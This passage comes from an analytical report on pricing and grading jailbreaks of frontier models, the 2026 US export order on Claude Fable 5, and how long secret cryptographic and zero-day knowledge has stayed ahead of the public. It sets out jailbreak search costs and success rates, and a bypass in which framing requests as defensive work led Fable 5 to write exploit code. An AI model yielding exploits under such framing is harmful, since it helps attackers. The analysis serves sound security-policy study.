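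An attacker needs only one jailbreak, but has to test it enough to trust it. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who tries candidates in random order. The attacker tests each one on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and otherwise continues up to 103 requests. That is the number needed to distinguish a technique that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of accepting a bad one and a 20% risk of rejecting a good one. The expected cost is

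cost = *c* × [8 + *s* × (103 − 8)] × (*N* / *W*) × *R*

Here *c* is the average price of one request, *s* is the share of candidates that survive the first eight requests, and *N* is the number of candidates tested. *W* is the number expected to pass both tests, so an attacker must try *N* / *W* candidates on average to find one that works. *R* raises the cost when the successful jailbreaks are near-copies of each other, because near-copies don't reveal separate weaknesses. By this method, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the subject, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Biology is again the exception, because the random attacks found nothing there on either model.

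When no candidate works, *W* is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues replaced *W* with 3, using a standard statistical rule. If a search of this size produced three working jailbreaks on average, it would have about a 5% chance of finding none. Finding none in 1,000 random attacks therefore suggests, with 95% confidence, that no more than about three in 1,000 work, so an attacker would need to try at least 333 on average to find one. Testing that many would cost about $14,200.

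This figure depends on how long FAR.AI searched and does not measure how strong the safeguards are. It is the same for Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and biology on Grok 4.5. A longer search that also found nothing would have produced a higher figure for the same models. The figure is also an average, although the paper presents it as the least an attacker would have to spend. If three in 1,000 attacks worked, an attacker would have about a one in ten chance of finding one within 35 tries, at roughly a tenth of the expected cost.

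The announcement's claim that prices vary more than a hundredfold compares the $58 average with the $14,200 bound, which were calculated differently. Applying the second method to all three models gives a gap of at least 70-fold to 140-fold, depending on the subject, between Grok 4.5 and the two strongest models. The ranking of the models is more robust than the prices, and it stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions.

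The prices cover only the fees for sending requests to the models, not the wages of the people who built the toolkit or the cost of replacing accounts that a company closes. For a state, these would probably far exceed the fees, so none of the figures can serve as a budget for a state's operation. An analyst can learn more from the expert attacks, which succeeded mostly where random ones already did. This suggests that the red-teamer who designed them was better at exploiting known weak points than at finding new ones.

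### A scale for severity

The six questions establish what a finding shows, but companies and governments also need a quick way to tell each other how serious it is. Anthropic published a draft scale for hacking-related jailbreaks after a dispute with the US government over one such finding. The scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, has five bands: none, low, medium, high and critical. Anthropic intends each band to be several times more serious than the one below it.

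The band depends on four scores, or axes:

- **Capability gain** gets the top score for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on only a single software flaw scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
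- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score.

The sum of the scores sets a minimum band, which Anthropic can raise but not lower. It may raise the band if, for instance, the jailbreak has already revealed a serious flaw in widely used software or no fix is likely soon.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw that month, so a jailbreak that let a model find it would have ranked as serious. Today the same jailbreak would fall into the lowest band, because every scanner detects the flaw and the model adds nothing. A severity score needs a date, because an old score may overstate what the same jailbreak would give an attacker now.

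The discoverability score can mislead anyone estimating what a state can do. A technique scores zero if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted finder keeps it confidential. This makes sense for a company deciding what to fix first, since few criminals will find such a technique soon. But a state can pay specialists for those months, and it may even prefer a technique that is hard to find, because outsiders are less likely to stumble on it and get it fixed.

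Two other features fit amateurs better than states. Ease of weaponization matters less to a service that employs people skilled with AI models. Anthropic also lowers the capability-gain score when an expert has to pick out the good answers, but a state has experts who can do that. The score may also overstate a state's gain, because Anthropic measures it against publicly available tools and a state may have better tools of its own.

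An analyst can still use the scale by taking the four scores separately and ignoring the total. Breadth can stay as it is. The analyst has to measure capability gain again, against what the state in question already has, and replace discoverability with an estimate of how many skilled people it would take to find the technique and how long they would need. The hours from contests are very useful for this estimate.

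In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares it to CVSS, the software industry's scale for rating security flaws, and lists capability gain, scope and ease of deployment among the new system's criteria. A shared system would make it easier to compare jailbreaks of different companies' models. It would help in judging states' capabilities only if the separate scores were public too, because a single total can't be adjusted for a different kind of attacker.

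### Two findings compared

The 620 harmful answers from Fable 5 are consistent with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak of the same model. The 620 were single answers on subjects from privacy to misinformation, Fable 5's particular weak point, and almost none helped with developing ransomware or attacks on software. FAR.AI counted only reusable techniques and left out adaptive attacks, which produced most of the 620.

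The table shows grades for the 620 answers and for FAR.AI's 63 universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5. The jailbreaks support a stronger claim about what a state can do, because each one is reusable. However, Grok 4.5 is a less well-defended model, and it is uncertain how much extra help a state would get from it.

| Question | 620 harmful answers from Fable 5 | 63 universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
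| Which model and version? | Claude Fable 5; the results differ for Fable 5.1 | Grok 4.5, as it stood in mid-July 2026 |
| What access? | An ordinary customer's | An ordinary customer's |
| How many attempts? | 66,374, with a 5% success rate for the best method | 1,000 random attacks, of which 6.3% were universal in at least one subject |
| Who judged the answers? | Five AI models, at least four of which had to agree | One AI model applying three tests, which staff checked against 600 hand-labelled answers |
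| Correct and dangerous? | Judged harmful; many on subjects of little use for weapons or hacking | Specific and on serious subjects; nobody tested correctness |
| Do weaker tools give the same? | Often: the older Opus 4.8 gave 1,315 harmful answers in the same study | Possibly: a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro had answered the same requests |
| What could a state do? | Get occasional harmful answers by automated trial and error | Get repeated help with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives or hacking, but not biology |

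## A government draws the inference: the export order on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government treated a jailbreak as evidence of what foreign intelligence services could do. Amazon researchers had bypassed one of Claude Fable 5's safeguards within two days of the model's release, and officials concluded that America's adversaries could do the same. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut the model down worldwide for 18 days. The officials were probably right that other states could repeat the jailbreak, but there is much less public evidence that it would have given them anything they lacked.

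### From release to recall

Anthropic and the government were already on bad terms when the company released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 9 June. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the administration had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report of a second quarrel. The government had approved 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Even so, a person close to Anthropic told Freifeld and Shepardson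 (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*) that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

Accounts differ on how Amazon's finding reached the White House. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon told Anthropic first, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials on the evening of 11 June and the next morning.

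At about 1pm on Friday 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued in three calls that the bypass was narrow. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt it had "proof". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21pm. It required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. Both models were offline by about 10pm.

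Although Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, it came back first, on 26 June, for American organisations that the government had approved. This makes sense if officials worried mainly about who the users were, since they knew who was using Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, citing an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. Anthropic had promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new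 classifier.

### The officials' reasons

The trade publication CyberScoop gives the clearest version of the inference. Its article *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that the administration decided that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. CyberScoop does not attribute this reasoning to a named official, and neither Lutnick nor the presidential adviser David Sacks put it that way in the statements the press quoted.

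Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that the government did not release Lutnick's letter, but Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One lets the Commerce Department put temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The second power fits CyberScoop's version well, because it concerns what a foreign service might do and requires no evidence that any service has done it. But Lutnick did not explain what the models would enable such a service to do.

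Lawyers found the order's breadth harder to defend than the concern behind it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave the finding of risk a factual basis. But the firm knew of no precedent for using such a finding to control access by every foreign person worldwide. The Commerce Department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely did not count as an export.

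In a fuller account on X, Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything and said officials had given the company no details to work from.

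Other officials relied less on the jailbreak in their argument. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that one said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. An official also told Axios that rival models did not need the same treatment because none surpassed Mythos's level. On this view, the danger lies in the underlying model, and almost any doubt about its safeguards would be a reason to withdraw it.

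Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When a member asked who had carried out the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing centre. S&P Global's coverage of the hearing (2026) doesn't include the evaluation's findings.

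The government may also have had secret intelligence. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said officials suspected a China-linked group of accessing Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. A day later, *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) summarised the story as a suspicion that the group had used Amazon's jailbreak, which is a different claim. A group with access to Mythos would have had little need to jailbreak Fable 5. If Albergotti's source was right, the failure was in choosing who got accounts or in keeping intruders out of them, and Amazon's finding is not evidence about either.

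### The re-test on weaker models

Amazon's researchers got past the safeguard by presenting the request as routine defensive work. Fable 5 then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. After the shutdown, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, and tried the same tasks on weaker models.

Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 were among the models that found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could also produce the same demonstration of an exploit. The eight that Anthropic names are these three, GPT-5.4 and four other Claude models, the weakest of which was the small, cheap Haiku 4.5.

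Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, and it did not publish how many attempts each model needed or how much guidance the testers gave. The tasks also limit what the re-test can show. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report, writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. If Haiku 4.5 can write the same exploit as Fable 5, the task is too easy to reveal what Fable 5 can do that Haiku 4.5 can't.

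The re-test therefore shows that Amazon's examples did not demonstrate a capability gain, but it doesn't rule out a gain from the same technique against better-defended software. A more informative experiment would test whether Fable 5, with the bypass applied, could do tasks that Mythos 5 can do and Opus 4.8 can't. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it describes no such experiment.

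Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and the new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's assessment is public only through Anthropic's account. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that officials had told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations. The assessment is still awkward for the administration, because it covers the safeguards that were in place when officials ordered the shutdown. CAISI and the officials could both be right, since safeguards can be very strong overall and still have a gap.

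The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the few answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need. It also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. Opus 4.8, which answers the blocked requests, found the same vulnerabilities in the re-test, so an attacker might get a similar answer from the weaker model. If the re-test reflects everything the technique could do, the classifier removed very little danger. It matters more if the technique could have produced answers from Fable 5 that were more useful to an attacker than those in Amazon's examples.

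### Who had read Amazon's report

Most people who argued publicly about Amazon's report had not seen it, and most of those who had seen it had a stake in the outcome.

| Party | Had read the report? | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Wrote it | Had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic |
| The administration | Yes | Was in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models |
| Anthropic | Yes | Had lost its best products while preparing to sell shares to the public |
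| Katie Moussouris | Yes, because Anthropic showed it to her | Runs a security company and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee |
| Other signatories of the open letter | Apparently not | Many use such models in their work |

Amazon's investment gave it a reason to keep quiet, so its warning deserves some weight. Publicly, the company said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* cites people familiar with Amazon's concerns, who said they centred on Fable 5 writing proofs of concept, which are pieces of code that demonstrate a flaw. Security teams also write such code to understand and fix flaws. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, according to Herrera and Nolan. That concern would have supported an industry-wide rule better than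 an order against one company.

Anthropic argued that every safeguard in the industry has narrow gaps like this one, and that applying the government's standard to everyone would stop all new releases. In its first statement, on 12 June, it mentioned only a small number of minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. On 30 June it acknowledged that Fable 5 had also written code to exploit one of the vulnerabilities.

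Moussouris's account is the most useful because she had read the report and was not a party to the dispute. Anthropic chose her, but she told The Atlantic, in a passage reproduced by Willison (2026), that it was not paying her. She thought Amazon had documented the everyday work of defenders, who find a flaw, fix it and test the repair. She predicted that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse for defenders. The new classifier partly supports her prediction, since it blocks the technique but interferes with ordinary programming.

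Her argument does not settle how dangerous the bypass was, because a model that can find a flaw for a defender can also find it for an attacker. The danger depends on whether the attacker could have found the flaw just as easily without Fable 5. Nearly 150 people signed an open letter against the order, organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security. According to CyberScoop, the signatories wrote that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "are not uniquely good", and that other models, including Chinese ones, could reproduce what Amazon had reported. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read the report. Their letter is therefore weak evidence of what the report contained, but much better evidence of what other models can do, because they use those models at work.

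The administration's supporters could point out that Anthropic itself had judged Mythos 5 too dangerous for general release, as noted by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that had no part in the dispute. If Fable 5's safeguards were easy to bypass, the public could reach much the same model, and the government would have good reason to step in. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that, according to administration officials, Amazon and five other companies had already unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Neither Moussouris nor Anthropic describes anything like this in Amazon's report, and Fox Business does not name the other five companies or describe what they found.

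### Applying the four premises

The technique got past a safeguard, and no party disputes what Fable 5 then produced. It is less clear whether that output was harmful. Anthropic places it within its safety margin, where classifiers block requests that are probably harmless, but it is doubtful that a working exploit fits that description, even when the flaw is minor.

The officials had good reason to assume that a foreign service could find the technique. Amazon's researchers found it in two days at most, and Anthropic told officials that the bypass was relatively simple. Russia and China both have people who could do this. The press described the technique within three days of the order, so any service could then read about it, although the model was already offline.

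A foreign service could very probably have used the technique on Fable 5 as well. Anthropic prohibits the use of its products from within China, but it admitted that it could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. It gave this as its reason for shutting out everyone, and the admission is also good evidence for the government's argument.

The technique still worked on 12 June, when Lutnick signed the order. It has mostly stopped working since 1 July. However, the 99% figure applies to the technique in Amazon's report and doesn't show how well the classifier would stop a new variant.

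The inference about access is therefore sound, at least for states with capable services. On 12 June such a state could have used Fable 5 to find simple flaws in software and, at least once, to write code that exploited one. But the re-test suggests that it could have done the same with Kimi K2.7, which China's services could have used without jailbreaking an American model. Knowing that a state could get access to Fable 5 adds almost nothing to an estimate of what the state can do, because the capability gain in Amazon's examples was close to zero.

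In CyberScoop's version, the officials reasoned that "if our researchers can jailbreak it, so can our adversaries." This addresses only whether adversaries could perform the jailbreak, and it would be equally true of one that revealed harmless information. To conclude that the jailbreak threatened national security, officials also had to assume that anyone who passed one safeguard could reach everything the safeguards protected, a step CyberScoop's version leaves out. That would follow from a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic reports that testers had found none for Fable 5 by 30 June, and Amazon's report, as Moussouris describes it, does not contain one.

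### What would have justified the order

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask for the missing facts. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) asks whether the capability was unique to one model, whether unrestricted models also had it, and whether the department had tested them all to the same standard. The strongest justification for the order would have been a test showing that Fable 5, with the bypass, could break into software that no other available model could. Success on many targets would have strengthened the case, because an attacker could then have relied on the technique for a whole operation.

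Evidence that a foreign service was already using Fable 5 for attacks would also have mattered a lot, even without a perfect comparison. Skilled hackers who choose one model over free alternatives presumably get something from it that the others lack. The reported suspicion about a China-linked group falls short of such evidence because it concerned Mythos and came without details.

The government would still have needed a reason to bar every foreign national. A narrower order might have required Anthropic to block the technique, or to suspend Fable 5's work on software security until it did. Rozenshtein warned that controls on the models could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, because many of Anthropic's staff are foreign. The shutdown also took the model away from defenders in the United States and allied countries, while attackers could use the other models that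 had passed the re-test.

Officials did not have all these facts on 12 June and could not be expected to. They had a warning from a credible company, a model whose maker had called its unguarded version dangerous, and no quick way to tell how extensive the bypass was. A brief pause was defensible on thin evidence, because a government can restore access to a model in a day but cannot undo an attack on a power grid. That argument weakens the longer the pause lasts, because anyone with accounts on other models could have run the most useful check, which was to give those models Amazon's tasks.

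The government may have done this and more. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites an official who said the government had run its own tests, but it gives no results. If those tests showed Fable 5 doing something dangerous that no other available model could do, the order had a better basis than the public record shows. If they matched Anthropic's re-test, officials had good evidence that a foreign service could jailbreak the model but very little evidence that it would have gained anything by doing so.

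## How long secret knowledge has stayed ahead of public knowledge

The officials who restricted Fable 5 were reasoning from a jailbreak they could read about. A foreign intelligence service may also hold jailbreaks that nobody else has seen, and an analyst who wants to allow for them needs a rough idea of how far ahead of the public such services usually are. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of this lead for AI models. In codebreaking, a few secret discoveries were eventually made public along with their dates, so it is easy to work out how long they preceded the public versions. For software flaws, two studies from 2017 estimated how often a second party finds a flaw that someone already knows about.

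### Lead times in cryptography

Public-key encryption lets people who have never shared a secret key send each other messages that an eavesdropper can't read. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and three researchers at MIT devised RSA, the best-known public-key system, in 1977. In December 1997 GCHQ, the British codebreaking agency, announced that its staff had done the same work earlier. James Ellis had suggested the idea in 1970, and Clifford Cocks had worked out what was essentially RSA in 1973. Their colleague Malcolm Williamson also contributed, according to *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, a US government profile of Diffie. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, reported that GCHQ claimed to have found both RSA and Diffie and Hellman's method and kept them secret.

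GCHQ was about six years ahead of the public on the idea of public-key cryptography and about four years ahead on RSA. It kept its work secret for 27 years, but for the last 21 of them the idea was already public and only GCHQ's earlier discovery of it was still secret.

GCHQ's claim to have invented public key cryptography first has held up, although its arrival two decades late was reason for some suspicion. GCHQ began publishing a series of six papers written between 1970 and 1987, and Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention. The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis’s papers on public key cryptography* reported that the agency's director later released the two papers Ellis had written in 1970.

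A much longer lead concerns differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking ciphers. The attacker chooses pairs of messages that differ in a known way, gets them encrypted, and compares the results. Many ciphers mix the secret key into the message with an operation called XOR, written ⊕, and the key *k* drops out when the attacker compares the two messages *a* and *b*:

(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

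The attacker can therefore follow the difference between the messages into the cipher without knowing the key. Some output differences occur more often than others, and with a very large number of message pairs the attacker can use this to work out the key.

IBM's researchers knew about differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers, by 1974, when they were designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the cipher that the US government adopted in 1977. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994), written by a member of the team, reports that they built DES to resist the attack. After discussions with the NSA, they kept both the attack and their design rules secret so that the United States would not lose an advantage over other countries. Some of the ideas appeared in open research in 1988. In 1989, the Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir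 demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES without revealing how it worked, and another researcher published the method in 1990.

The lead was therefore 14 to 16 years, or longer if the NSA knew the technique before IBM did. Biham and Shamir write in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that IBM had to keep the secret for 18 years, but the public had the method by the end of that time.

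IBM and the NSA could keep this lead for so long partly because they had few competitors. Academic cryptography was then a very small field. According to *The Legacy of DES*, nobody outside the NSA had the expertise to analyse the cipher when IBM submitted it, although IBM's own team evidently did. By contrast, thousands of people attack AI models in public, so a secret jailbreaking method would be unlikely to stay secret as long.

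A third case is harder to date. In 2012 security researchers announced that they had discovered Flame, a spying program that had infected computers mainly in the Middle East. Press reports attributed it to the United States and Israel. Its creators had forged a Microsoft certificate so that Windows would accept the program as a genuine update. This required two different files with the same MD5 fingerprint, a short code that is supposed to identify a file. The Dutch cryptographer Marc Stevens analysed the forgery and found that they had used an unpublished method. But Stevens and other academics had published a method of the same general kind in 2007, and had helped forge a certificate with such a method in 2008. Flame therefore shows that somebody was doing advanced research in secret, but not that they were ahead of public research.

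Outsiders have sometimes found weaknesses before intelligence agencies did. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls using a method designed by the NSA but let officials with legal authority decrypt them. A year later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the encryption and shut the officials out. The NSA may have known about this weakness and accepted it, but if so, it let the government promote a product that failed at its main purpose. Also in 1993, Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric published linear cryptanalysis, which breaks DES with fewer messages than differential cryptanalysis needs. Coppersmith's list of design rules includes one against this general type of weakness, but DES resists Matsui's attack less well than it resists differential cryptanalysis, which suggests that its designers had not foreseen the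 attack.

| Discovery | Known in secret | Known in public | Lead over the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years |
| RSA | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | 1988 to 1990 | 14 to 16 years |
| Flame's MD5 method | By 2012 | A similar method in 2007 | Unclear, possibly none |
| Clipper chip weakness | Unknown | 1994 | None known |
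| Linear cryptanalysis | No sign of it | 1993 | None known |

An average of these leads would mean very little, because the table can include only cases that somebody has revealed. Suppose a service made ten discoveries in 1980, and the public catches up with five of them after five years and the other five after 60. An observer today would know about only the first five and would calculate an average lead of five years instead of the true 32.5. The average could also overstate the agencies' lead, because they have little reason to announce that they learned something from an academic journal, so the times when they were behind tend to go unrecorded. The cases show that leads of four to 16 years have happened, but not how common they are.

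### A private stockpile of software flaws

Examining a whole stockpile, including the secrets still in it, avoids this bias. Ablon and Bogart (2017) did this for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. A private group, which they call BUSBY, gave them data on 207 exploits (code that uses a flaw to break into a computer) that it had developed or bought between 2002 and 2016. Ablon and Bogart thought the collection was fairly representative of what a sophisticated state might hold.

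Ablon and Bogart checked whether each flaw had become public by March 2016, and more than half had not. They included the exploits that were still secret when calculating how long exploits lasted, counting one that had been secret for eight years as lasting at least eight. On average, an exploit lasted 6.9 years after the group first found the flaw. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart looked for features that would predict how long an exploit lasted, such as the type of flaw or whether the software's code was public, and found none that was statistically significant. They had few flaws that had become public to analyze, so they could have missed a real pattern.

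The study's best-known figure is its rediscovery rate of about 5.7% a year. Ablon explains the calculation in the slides for a talk also called *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. At the end of each year, the researchers counted what share of the flaws in the stock others had found and disclosed, then removed those flaws before the next count. The rate is the median of the yearly shares. It falls to 0.87% with 90-day periods and rises to 40% with all 14 years as a single period, so a rediscovery rate can't be interpreted without knowing the length of time it covers.

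The two headline figures also don't fit together neatly. At a steady 5.7% yearly risk of exposure, a flaw would last about 17 years on average, not 6.9. An average life of 6.9 years implies a yearly risk of about 13%. The use of a median probably explains part of the gap, since it gives little weight to unusual years in which many flaws came out at once. The life expectancy is also based on only 127 exploits. For estimating the yearly risk to a similar stockpile, a range of about 6% to 13% would be better than the lower figure alone.

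Once the group had found a flaw, it took a median of 22 days to build an exploit. About 71% of exploits took a month or less, and the slowest took 955 days. These times leave out the search for the flaw, which generally takes longer. Ablon and Bogart suggest that the group worked fast because its members kept attacking the same kinds of software and could reuse parts of earlier exploits. The few exploits it bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, which matters to any service that buys its tools.

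All of this evidence comes from one group, which withheld some exploits, possibly its best, because of continuing operations. A flaw counted as secret might also have been known to a rival who kept quiet, or to a software maker who fixed it without saying so.

Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, points out that the RAND study measures how often secret flaws become public, while critics of government stockpiles mostly want to know how often a hostile service finds the same flaw. RAND's comparison is the right one for estimating a state's lead over the public, but Clary's other objection, that the study does not cover theft, still applies. A stolen stockpile can become public overnight, as happened when the Shadow Brokers released NSA hacking tools.

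### Why another study found more rediscovery

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found higher rediscovery rates using a different method. They collected 2,679 serious flaws from the records of four software projects and counted how many had been reported by at least two separate parties before the fix became public. The rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for the Firefox browser and 21.9% for Android, Google's phone software. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had only two rediscoveries among 57 flaws.

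These are corrected figures. The first version of the paper relied on labels in Chrome's database that marked some reports as duplicates even though Google's own testing software had generated both. *What You See Is What You Get* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) acknowledged the error. It also withdrew a claim about the NSA's stock of flaws, because no public evidence shows what kinds the agency keeps.

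| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | 207 exploits held by one private group | 2,679 serious flaws reported to four software projects |
| What counts as rediscovery | The public learns of a flaw that the group holds | A second party reports the same flaw |
| Period observed | Up to 14 years | Until the fix becomes public |
| Rate | 5.7% a year, or 0.87% in 90 days | 12.7% overall, from 3.5% to 21.9% by project |

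The difference in observation periods makes the gap more surprising. The count in *Taking Stock* ends when a flaw is fixed, because hardly anyone reports a flaw that is already public, so its method should miss many rediscoveries. Yet for Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

The two studies' results probably differ mainly because they followed different people and different flaws. People who report flaws to Google often search the same code with similar tools, and whatever draws one of them to a piece of code may draw others. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until two teams found it within days of each other in 2014. BUSBY's researchers looked for flaws useful in secret operations, and may have searched in places and ways that bounty hunters did not. Easy flaws also attract more finders. Bugcrowd, a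 company that runs bounty programmes, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had duplicates, compared with 28.1% of those one severity level down.

The Shadow Brokers' leak of NSA flaws offers a small check on both studies. Herr and colleagues note that someone else had already found and used one of five serious flaws in the release. That is 20%, but with only five cases the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%, and the five may not resemble the rest of the NSA's stock.

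RAND's rediscovery rate is the better starting point for a state's stockpile because it describes flaws that someone was keeping secret for use. The rates in *Taking Stock* are a better guide to what happens when many people search the same product at once. Many people search leading AI models this way, so a secret jailbreak may be more likely to be rediscovered than BUSBY's flaws were.

### Whether AI is shortening the life of zero-days

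Both studies describe a time when people found flaws slowly, before AI models sped up the search. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, cite a count of more than 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws by 13 November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI has measurably changed the pace of both discovery and exploitation. AI has also changed the kinds of flaws people find. Kovacs (2026), in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*, reports that flaws discovered by AI are more likely to let an attacker run code on a remote machine, a capability an intelligence service would want to keep secret.

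If the public found flaws at random from a fixed pool, doubling the number it finds each year would double the risk that it finds any given secret flaw. The average life of a secret flaw, which RAND estimated at 6.9 years, would fall to about three and a half. But searchers don't pick at random, and many of the 100,000 flaws are presumably in software that no intelligence service cares about.

Overlap between searchers is modest even when they use AI. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Echo had three models search the same three open-source projects. After Echo removed duplicates and false alarms, 121 possible flaws remained. All three models had found one of them, exactly two models had found 20, and only one model had found each of the other 100. So 17% of the possible flaws had more than one finder, which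 is within the range that Herr and colleagues reported for human searchers and older tools.

*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) describes Google's comparison of two tools that search for flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, the programming language of most web pages. BigSleep uses an AI model to read new code, while Fuzzilli uses an older method, generating test programs until something crashes. In everyday use from April to September 2026, BigSleep found 45 security flaws and Fuzzilli found 37, with an overlap of 25%. The true overlap is probably higher, since engineers may fix a flaw that one tool has reported before the other finds it. Separate experiments on flaws reported since 2023 put the overlap at about 60%.

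These results suggest that a service loses some kinds of flaws faster than others. Fuzzilli usually starts testing new code in Chrome within hours, and BigSleep reviews it daily, so a flaw that either tool can find will seldom survive long enough to join a stockpile, though one that both miss could last for years. A service that searches with its own unusual methods therefore has a better chance of keeping the flaws it finds than one that uses the same commercial models as everyone else.

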